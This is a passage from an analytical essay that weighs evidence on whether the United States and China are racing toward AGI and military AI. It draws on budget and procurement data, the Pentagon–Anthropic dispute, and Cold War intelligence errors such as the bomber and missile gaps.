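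Third, the AGI clause, the "extraordinary measures", the draft export controls and the *Qiushi* warning together make it more plausible than it was in 2025 that Chinese leaders take AGI seriously, though none of these policy signals commits the state to reaching it first.

China's reaction to the American calls for a slowdown fits either position. In September its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. That sounds like a refusal to stop, but it could also be an objection to Amodei's essay, which had warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Few governments would welcome a proposal that began by describing them as the threat.

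Xi has been friendlier to safety rules than Trump. On a visit to the White House later that month, he urged safeguards (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), and the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Xi again called for cooperation, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). After their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, but the two agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

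A country that wasn't racing might well make Xi's proposals, but so might one that was racing and losing, because limits on the most advanced models would mostly bind the United States. An offer that required a concession from China, such as letting foreign inspectors into Horinger, would be more revealing.

The evidence for a race is stronger on the American side than on the Chinese side. The US government talks about winning, restricts China's access to chips and cites China as its reason for not slowing down, though its chip sales to China and its hold on new models don't fit a single-minded race. The public record to December 2026 shows that the Chinese government wants to be strong in AI and independent of American suppliers, but not that it is moving faster towards AGI because it expects Americans to get there.

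### What a secret programme would do to the record

A government might hide an AGI programme, as the United States hid the Manhattan Project. How reassuring the lack of public evidence is depends on how hard such a programme would be to hide. Suppose a Chinese programme would leave public traces 60% of the time, and false reports would appear 5% of the time if there were no programme. Someone who starts at 50% and finds no public evidence should lower the probability of a programme to about 30%. If a real programme would leave traces only 10% of the time, the same lack of evidence should lower the probability only to about 49%.

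The size of a programme would be harder to hide than its purpose. Epoch AI could date the opening of individual buildings at Horinger from fans, parked cars and a little water vapour. Smuggled parts would also make little difference. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would produce only about a ninth as much computing power as Nvidia. A secret Chinese project larger than the biggest American ones is therefore very unlikely for now.

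But a satellite can't show what the chips are used for. A data centre that runs a chatbot for shoppers looks the same from above as one that trains a model for the state, and a government could take over part of a commercial data centre without adding a cooling tower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using its computing power without better information, such as checks on who the customers are. The best signs of a hidden programme might be gaps in the public record: prominent researchers who stop publishing, a leading developer that stops releasing its models, or large amounts of computing power with no visible customers. Each can have a commercial explanation, so several together would be much stronger evidence than any one alone.

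American officials may have secret intelligence that settles the question, and outsiders can't check it. But people with access to secrets can still get the answer wrong, as some Americans did when they discounted British evidence about the German bomb.

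## Whether there is a race in military AI

Scholars usually speak of an arms race when two hostile states build up their forces unusually fast at the same time. The political scientist Michael Wallace put numbers on "unusually fast" in 1979, and Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied them to AI. By Wallace's figures, military spending normally grows 4–5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10% a year and can reach 20–25%. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5% growth and in about seven at 10%.

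Wallace also required that the rivalry, rather than domestic politics, cause the growth. Nioutsikos objects to researchers who skip this requirement and assume that any two rivals who are both arming must be in a race. Passing the threshold is therefore only a first test. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, and Wallace's index may have counted build-ups by only one side.

### Why total budgets say little about AI

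The Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this is 42% more than the year before, which is far above Wallace's threshold. But most of the increase has little to do with AI. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* lists $113 billion for the defence industry, including over $48 billion for critical minerals, and another $47 billion for munitions. The United States was also fighting a war with Iran that year.

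Spending on military AI can also grow very fast with little effect on total military spending. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget, so doubling that spending would have raised the budget by only about 0.7%. China's announced defence budget rose 7.2% in 2025, which is below Wallace's threshold but consistent with almost any rate of growth in Chinese military AI spending.

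A better measure would combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What to record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Budget lines | Money granted to, and spent on, named AI and autonomy programmes | Classified programmes, and AI inside ordinary weapons |
| Procurement notices | Number, value, deadline and purpose, counted the same way every year | Secret orders, and whether the product worked |
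| Fielded systems | Deliveries to military units, and the tasks each system does without a person | Software updates that make old equipment more autonomous |
| Rules | Who must approve an autonomous weapon, which exemptions officials grant, and what AI may do in nuclear command | Secret exemptions, and whether units obey |

Researchers should again choose their indicators in advance because, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns, "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

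### Scharre's argument with newer figures

In 2021 Scharre concluded that there was no AI arms race because military AI spending was far too small. The United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions, since they were hostile to each other and roughly comparable in strength. Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened.

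Nobody seems to have published a 2026 figure comparable to the $5 billion estimate. The closest figures are the Pentagon's requests for autonomous systems, reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The shares for 2026 and 2027 are calculated from the total budget.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Billions of dollars | Share of defence budget |
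|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development (estimate) | 5 | 0.7% |
| 2026 | Autonomous systems (request) | 13.4 | about 1.3% |
| 2027 | Autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack (request) | 53.6 | about 3.6% |

The table supports the claim that the Pentagon wants to spend much more on autonomy, but it can't be used to calculate a growth rate for military AI because its rows cover different things. The first row is research on AI, while the others include the drones themselves, some of which a soldier steers by hand. The last row also covers more than the one above it. If the rows were comparable, they would show spending growing about 18% a year between 2020 and 2026, then quadrupling under the 2027 request.

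Scharre's argument also had a weakness that newer figures don't fix. Wallace's threshold measures growth, while the 0.7% figure measures size, and a small programme can grow at 50% a year for a long time. Scharre was right that AI was too small to push the total over the threshold. But if we apply the threshold to a single technology such as AI, nearly every new one will pass it at first, because anything that starts near zero grows quickly in percentage terms. Civilian AI is also growing quickly. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet raised their capital spending by about two thirds in 2025, so an army that raised its AI budget by a third that year would have increased its spending more slowly than those companies did.

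The most striking figure is the administration's 2027 request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that tests and integrates drones. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG received in 2026. Most of the request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calls relying on it a bet.

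CSIS reports that the administration requested $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, but by late August 2026 the budget resolutions in both chambers of Congress contained only $60 billion. If Congress cut everything in proportion, the roughly $103 billion for "next-generation technology and autonomy" would fall to about $18 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them through the ordinary budget. This includes an extra $3 billion for DAWG, which is 13 times its 2026 funding but about 5% of the amount requested for it.

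The committee is cautious partly because it wants steady annual funding. It points out that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier one-off defence package, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money. A huge request shows what the administration wants, but the money may arrive late or not at all, and the Pentagon may not be able to spend it quickly.

Even the unclassified American figures are vague. CSIS notes that the Pentagon has published little about what the money in these central accounts would buy. Outsiders cannot see the classified part of the budget.

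### What Chinese procurement notices reveal

China publishes no military AI budget, so researchers count procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has done most of this work. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. A later CSET study covered 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* reports that 1,560 organisations won at least one award and 338 won more than one.

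*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals, the documents that invite companies to bid, from the same two years. *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List From Open Source Supply Chain*, by the security company Rescana, puts the number at over 9,000 and reports that most had fairly small budgets and deadlines of up to six months. This looks more like wide experimentation than mass production. The PLA is trying out AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

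These studies do not give a reliable growth rate because they counted different things. The first counted about 350 equipment contracts awarded by the PLA and state-owned arms companies in 2020. The later study counted AI-related awards more broadly and found about 1,430 a year. Some or all of this fourfold increase may come from the difference in counting. Measuring growth would require running the same search on the same websites for every year and checking that the PLA had not changed what it publishes.

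The notices are also all unclassified, so China's most sensitive projects probably never appear among them, and the share that does appear is unknown. A request shows that some part of the PLA wanted a system, and an award shows that it chose a supplier, but neither shows that soldiers use the system. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. Spectators could see that the machines existed, but not how much they could do without an operator.

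So Wallace's test is inconclusive. American funding requests pass the threshold, but it is uncertain how much Congress will provide, and there is no comparable Chinese figure.

### Reacting to each other or to Ukraine

The clearest case of a government starting a programme in response to a rival is Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in 2023. Defense One (2026) describes its aim as fielding vast numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it, she said China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people.

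By that explanation, Replicator was a reaction to China's large conventional force near Taiwan, not to Chinese AI. The Pentagon might have wanted autonomous drones just as much if the PLA had no AI.

The reaction was also slow. By 2025 Replicator had neither a permanent home nor steady funding, and Congress was criticising its lack of progress. The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and moved its work into DAWG. If fear of China had driven the Pentagon as strongly as the announcement suggested, its leaders would probably have rescued the programme sooner.

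Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the Pentagon's budget, was asked about the much larger request in 2026. He told DefenseScoop that Ukrainian forces could fight "drone-on-drone" at low cost and large scale, and that American forces needed to learn how to use this approach. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives both kinds of reason, naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats and criticizing the armed forces for being slow to apply lessons from recent battlefields.

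The war in Ukraine is a strong candidate for a common cause of military AI investment in different countries. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes the war as a laboratory for AI-enabled warfare, and notes that militaries elsewhere shifted money into autonomous systems and counter-drone defences as drones proved decisive there. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade lessons from the battlefield. An American and a Chinese general who watched the same videos of drones destroying tanks would both ask for drones, even if neither was thinking about the other.

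The same paper argues that the war also adds to competition between the great powers, so the two explanations can both be partly right. One way to separate them is to look at what each side buys. Most drones in Ukraine fly short distances over land, but the Taiwan Strait is more than 100 kilometres wide, and American forces would have to come from much farther away. If Ukraine is the main influence, the Pentagon should be buying mostly cheap short-range drones and defences against them. Long-range drones, unmanned boats and ways to supply scattered islands would suggest that it is planning for a conflict with China. The 2027 request includes money for supplying forces under attack, which fits a Pacific war, but the published figures don't list that money separately.

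The Chinese notices can be read the same way. Software for tracking ships would be far more useful against the US Navy than for applying lessons from Ukraine's trenches. But the US Navy was the main obstacle to a Chinese attack on Taiwan long before warships carried AI, so this too may be a reaction to American forces rather than to American AI. Requests for proposals describe products, so even 9,000 of them reveal little about motive.

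CSET, a research centre, argues that China's rapid prototyping should further motivate American leaders to reform how the Pentagon buys weapons. If the Pentagon sped up its purchasing for that reason, it would be reacting to Chinese progress in the sense relevant to a race. So far, though, this is only a recommendation.

DAWG's budget request may allow a direct test of whether China is reacting to the United States. The request was public, sudden and purely American, so it is close to a one-sided shock. If the PLA was reacting to American progress in autonomy, its requests for defences against drone swarms should have risen sharply in the months after April 2026, and by more than its requests for other AI systems. The CSET studies stop in December 2024, so they do not cover this period. China might also wait to see whether Congress provides the money, so no change in 2026 would be only weak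 evidence that the PLA was not reacting.

Public evidence shows more clearly that the United States has reacted to China's overall strength than that it has reacted to China's AI. The evidence does not establish that China is reacting to American military AI, which it would be doing in a real race. Still, the two countries' armed forces plan for a possible war with each other, so it would be surprising if neither paid attention to the other's AI.

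### Shortened tests and relaxed rules

Militaries sometimes cut tests even when they are not in a race. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow effect but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure, which the programme manager blamed on a funding deadline. That effect later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. If the Pentagon skips tests on an AI system, the reason may likewise be a budget cycle rather than competition with China.

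A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee careful testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. A researcher who measures only the total time to deployment would miss this rush into production.

The Pentagon has relaxed some of its checks. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent office for operational testing by about half, citing efficiency. The department's 2026 AI strategy lists testing and certification as possible obstacles to fast adoption, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not written into law. Hegseth's willingness to put speed ahead of alignment is good evidence of haste, because a military with better testing tools would not need to accept more risk. It is weaker evidence of a race with China, because the strategy doesn't name China as the reason for moving fast.

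A separate Pentagon directive, revised in January 2023, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but allows them to waive the review for urgent military need. These waivers would be the best thing to count. If they became common after Chinese advances and stayed rare otherwise, that would be a military counterpart of the shortened safety testing window. If they rose after an American war, that would suggest wartime need rather than a race.

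In Replicator's case, at least, a deadline aimed at China did not lead the Pentagon to give its troops every unproven system on time. According to DroneXL (2026), the Wall Street Journal exposed a string of test failures in September 2025, and the programme struggled to meet its targets for fielding drones.

Much less is known about Chinese testing. Scharre quotes the National Security Commission on AI, an official American body, which expected Russia and China to field systems tested less rigorously than American ones. Its forecast does not show what either country had actually done. An American official who believed this forecast might skip tests to keep up with the PLA, even if the PLA had taken no such shortcut.

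### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon's AI strategy had already called for contracts that allow any lawful use.

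A federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

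The episode shows that the Pentagon cared enough about unrestricted use to penalise one of the country's leading AI developers. It also shows that the developer would risk government business to keep two limits, even though competitors could take the contracts. We would not expect that from a company willing to give up any safeguard to stay ahead.

But it is poor evidence of a race with China. Armed forces would dislike letting a supplier decide which lawful missions they may carry out even without a foreign rival. Surveillance of Americans has no obvious connection to Chinese military AI. Shutting out a leading developer could even slow the Pentagon's adoption of the best models, which a military that believed a few months could decide a war would have reason to avoid. The Pentagon's refusal to rule out autonomous weapons also doesn't establish that it was about to field one using Claude,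 or that it had dropped its own reviews.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that several states have recently given similar assurances, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. A weaker state that was losing ground might want an automatic response in case an enemy's first strike killed its leaders.

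The pledges are evidence of restraint where a mistake would be worst, but leaders gave up little by making them if none wanted to hand over the decision anyway. The pledges also allow competition over AI that supports the decision. A president who decides personally, with ten minutes to act, may still rely on an AI system to identify the incoming missiles. If each side adopted such systems faster because the other had, they could be racing without breaking their pledges.

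It is also very hard to check whether a government has kept its word. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known in the West as "Dead Hand", and kept it secret throughout the Cold War.

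## How mistaken beliefs about races arise

In the 1950s the United States twice wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in weapons that could reach American cities, first bombers and then missiles. The CIA has since declassified much of the record, so we can follow each error from the first sighting to the final count and check whether people who judge China's AI are making similar errors.

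### The bomber gap

In April 1954 American air attachés in Moscow watched a rehearsal for the May Day air show and counted 12 to 20 of a new long-range jet bomber that Americans called the Bison. At another show on 13 July 1955 they counted 28. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Some analysts later suspected that the same planes had flown past twice, but Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed it.

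The analysts then estimated how many Bisons the Soviets could build. They estimated the factory's floor space from captured German aerial photographs, and assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that the Soviets would open a second factory. In 1956 the American intelligence agencies forecast in their joint National Intelligence Estimate that within four or five years the Soviets would have as many as 500 bombers able to attack the United States. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons, but the Soviet Union built about 90 before it stopped production in 1963.

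None of these assumptions was absurd, but errors in them multiply. An analyst who assumes two shifts instead of one, two factories instead of one, and batches of ten planes instead of five will get a forecast eight times too high. The Air Force's error was about that large, though its calculation was more complicated.

CIA economists led by Edward Proctor spotted the mistake about batches by reading tail numbers in the attachés' photographs. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when the factory had made each plane, and those dates left too little time for it to have built planes with the missing numbers. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh everything else it knew.

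Air Force intelligence based much of its estimate on the assumption that the Soviets wanted to be able to attack the main targets in the United States. American studies had found that this would take about 500 bombers. The Soviets could build that many in batches of ten but not in batches of five, so the analysts believed the batches were of ten. The Air Force also stood to gain from a high estimate, because it could use a large Soviet bomber fleet to argue for a large American one. The Army competed with the Air Force for money, and Army intelligence sided with the CIA.

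U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. One early flight photographed 30 Bison bombers at a single airfield, and analysts estimated the size of the fleet by multiplying that count by the number of bomber bases. Later flights found no Bisons at the other bases, so the 30 had apparently been the whole fleet.

By then the agencies had dropped their large bomber forecasts. They did so after the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, on the grounds that Moscow had chosen intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) instead. With that explanation, nobody had to ask whether the agencies had been wrong about what the Soviets wanted. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

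### The missile gap

The new belief started after the Soviets announced their first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik weeks later. In December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The evidence was thin, and by the summer of 1958 the Soviets had still tested only six.

The table compares forecasts of operational Soviet ICBM launchers with the number analysts later established. The 1957 figure, which counts missiles instead of launchers, comes from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Army and Navy figure for February 1960 comes from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, and the rest come from Bird and Bird.

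| Forecast made | For | Army and Navy | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 at the latest | – | 500 | – | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | about 140 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |

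The mistake arose partly because politicians treated the 1957 figure, an estimate of what the Soviets could build, as a forecast of what they would build. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, since the agencies now based their estimates on what the Soviets intended to do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the method had changed. The change made sense because an industrial country can build far more of almost any weapon than it does.

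But the agencies still had to guess at Soviet intentions, and they did so by imagining themselves in the Soviets' position. In February 1960 the CIA considered how many missiles Soviet planners would think they needed to attack American nuclear forces. It expected them to use "conservative assumptions in making so vital a calculation" (CIA, 1960), as a careful American planner would. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The first model worked well for launching satellites but was a poor weapon, because it needed enormous support facilities and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long.

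The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he said that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts accepted this as fact in June. Two years later Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles.

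American analysts had some evidence against a large missile force before they had Penkovskiy's. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that deploying 500 missiles on schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any trace of them. But the estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence did not mean no missiles had been deployed. That was reasonable when they could see so little of the country, but it meant that almost no finding could have lowered the forecast.

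Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, admitted in an unpublished note of February 1961 that the evidence was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt he had no choice because the missile was such a serious threat. Military planners need a figure to prepare for, and it is prudent for them to prepare for a bad case, but the public then takes that figure as a forecast.

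U-2 photographs could not settle the question because they covered the test centres but missed most of the places where missiles might be. The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights. In August the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the next year analysts checked suspected sites in satellite pictures and found that many were not missile sites or were in early construction. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead by then, and had probably been ahead since 1959.

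Several people had gained from the high figures. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, took Thomas Lanphier to the CIA to argue that the agency was undercounting Soviet tests. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and the Air Force used it to argue for more missiles. The Army and Navy also had an interest, but in a low figure, because they competed with the Air Force for funds, and their forecasts were the closest to the truth.

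### The German bomb and the Soviet Moon programme

The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb rested on better evidence than an air show. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany then stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, as Albert Einstein pointed out in his 1939 letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. Germany had the scientists and the ore, so it was reasonable to suspect a bomb programme. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the project. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the German scientists had achieved. As in the missile gap, the Americans had correctly judged that their rival could start a programme but had overestimated its progress.

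The opposite error, believing that a real race never happened, followed the race to the Moon. The Soviet government approved a crewed landing in 1964 and built a giant rocket for it, the N1, which failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. After Americans landed in July 1969, Soviet officials maintained that they had never been racing, and many people in the West believed them. In 1989, visiting American engineers saw the Soviet lunar lander at an institute in Moscow. American intelligence was less surprised than the public. It had confirmed the Moon programme from satellite photographs of the rocket's launch site in the 1960s, the same kind of evidence that had disproved the missile gap.

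Soviet leaders exaggerated their missiles and hid their Moon rocket, so their public statements were a poor guide to whether they were racing. Anyone who concluded from the missile gap that every claim of a Soviet race was false would have been wrong about the Moon. China's assurances that it is not racing deserve the same caution as Khrushchev's boasts.

### The same mistakes in judging China's AI

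DeepSeek's R1 had some of the effect of the Moscow air show. The model came out on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. According to Transformer, David Sacks took R1 as proof that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. One model is a very small sample, but other strong Chinese models followed, so the guess about Chinese developers turned out better than the Air Force's guess about bombers. R1 was evidence of what a company could do, but it revealed almost nothing about the Chinese government's plans.

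Americans have also read China's ambition in AI as a plan to build AGI. Transformer traces the fear of losing an AI race to a 2017 plan in which China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that the plan's target for 2030 was an AI industry worth a trillion yuan. That target is ambitious as industrial policy, but a government that expected AGI to transform the world economy would hardly measure success by it. The plan is also old evidence of China's intentions, because nearly everyone's expectations of AI have changed since 2017.

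Worst-case planning is even more tempting with AI than it was with missiles. If the first country to reach AGI could dominate all others permanently, then even a 5% chance that China is racing would justify expensive precautions. Members of Biden's team told Axios that they calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. They could have followed that policy even if they thought China probably wasn't racing. Outsiders who saw only the policy would probably conclude that the officials knew China was racing.

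Assuming that the rival thinks as you do is probably the most important of these errors in AI. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley expect AGI to come from ever larger language models, so they look for a Chinese version of that project. Some prominent Chinese scientists, such as Zhu Songchun, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. But assuming that the Chinese think differently is also a guess. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese officials could come to agree with them.

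China shows much less sign of bluffing than the Soviet Union did. Khrushchev claimed missiles he did not have, whereas leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek complain publicly about a shortage of advanced chips, as David Feith notes in a text published by the Hudson Institute. They may complain because they want Washington to let them buy more. American developers make far bolder claims about future AI. A Chinese analyst who took all those claims literally could overestimate the United States, much as CIA analysts overestimated Soviet missile production.

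### The 2024 call for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Obsolete looked for the evidence in the commission's annual report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending an American programme. It describes China's wish to lead in AI and to make its industry withstand American restrictions, but neither goal amounts to a race to AGI. Reuters printed Helberg's claim without challenging it, and far more people will have read the short news story than the report.

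The commissioners were also careless about the technology. They refer to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and define AGI both as matching humans and as surpassing the best humans at every task. These mistakes are a reason to doubt their technical judgment, but they have little bearing on what Beijing is planning.

The missing evidence matters more, because a commission whose job is to study China had plenty of space to support its most dramatic claim about the country and did not. That doesn't prove the claim false, since the commissioners may have had reasons they left out. But the commission asked Congress for a race, and the case for a race depends heavily on China also trying to reach AGI, even though someone could want the United States to get there first regardless.

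### Who uses the story of a race

Technology companies have often cited China when they wanted something from Washington. "When the chips are down", a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces this practice. One of the co-authors presents much of the material in an article for Transformer, which follows the argument about China from 2017 through advertisements, company submissions and congressional hearings, and notes which policy each speaker wanted.

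Companies have used competition with China to argue for very different policies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Dario Amodei has cited China as a reason to restrict chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

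Like Lanphier, some of the people who warned about China's AI efforts worked for companies that stood to gain from government spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch.

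*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the wider literature and cites critics who similarly argue that talk of an AI cold war exaggerates China's abilities and helps technology firms and defence contractors. Because the paper surveys critics' arguments, it adds little independent evidence that the critics are right.

Tracing who said what is a good way to show that companies find the story useful, but it can't show how much the story changed any law or whether the people telling it believe it. Transformer accepts that some of them do. It also discloses ties to one side of the dispute. Its main funder has close links with Anthropic and paid for research centres that helped shape Biden's chip controls.

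A claim can serve its speaker and still be true. A company that sells weapons will warn about a hostile neighbour whether or not the neighbour is arming. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an AI company would say China is racing if it were, and a 90% chance if it weren't. Someone who thought a race was 50% likely should raise that to about 51% after hearing the company say so. The company's motive makes its statement very weak evidence for a race, but not evidence against one.

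Low estimates of a rival can also support a speaker's case. Feith argues that the United States should protect its lead in chips, citing a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The figure may well be right, as the Army's and Navy's low forecasts nearly were, but it needs the same checking as a high one.

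Statements that go against a speaker's usual position are stronger evidence. The physicist Steve Hsu had long argued that China would overtake the West in technology. In 2024, after meeting investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing, Hsu reported no interest there in an AI arms race, according to a comment by the writer Gwern reprinted in Obsolete. These were one visitor's impressions and are two years old, but they are stronger evidence than the same remark from a Chinese diplomat would have been.

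### Why AI is harder to judge than missiles

Analysts argued for four years over how many missile launchers the Soviets had, even though launchers were large objects in fixed places. The argument was nearly over once satellites had photographed enough of the country.

AI has no unit that rivals can count to compare their progress. Data centres come closest, but satellite images of a site such as Horinger show only its size, not its purpose. Counting models is of little use because a government can copy a finished model onto thousands of machines in an afternoon.

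Benchmarks are a narrow measure, so a small gap on a leaderboard can make a company look like it is racing a rival when it is only following. Developers can train a model to do well on familiar kinds of test questions. A company can also use distillation to come close to a rival's scores, even if it couldn't make the next advance first.

The best models may also be missing from the leaderboard, since developers sometimes hold them back, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic with Mythos Preview. A developer knows about its own unreleased models but only its rivals' public ones. It could easily think it is further ahead than it is or, if nervous, assume that its rivals are hiding something better.

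AI is easier to study than Soviet missiles were in other ways. CIA scientists had to infer the missiles' size and weight from radar and intercepted signals, because no American had seen one. Anyone can download and test many of China's best models. Researchers also publish papers, change jobs and talk to foreigners. This openness gives outsiders a good idea of what Chinese developers can do. It reveals much less about what the Chinese government intends, and the claim that governments are racing depends on those intentions.

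### A checklist for claims that a rival is racing

1. Who is supposed to be racing, and to what? oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes two distinct AI contests with different rules. Evidence about one may not apply to the other.
2. What did someone actually observe, and how many assumptions separate it from the conclusion? Try halving the most doubtful ones.
3. Does the claim describe what the rival could do, or what it is likely to do?
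4. If the claim were true, what would the rival have to build, buy or hire? Has anyone looked for it, and could they have seen it?
5. Would the speaker say the same thing if there were no race? What do informed people with the opposite interest estimate?
6. Does the rival gain by looking faster than it is, or slower?
7. What finding would make the speaker drop the claim? If an earlier version failed, did the speaker reconsider the rival's aims or only switch to a new weapon?

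## Whether belief in a race can start one

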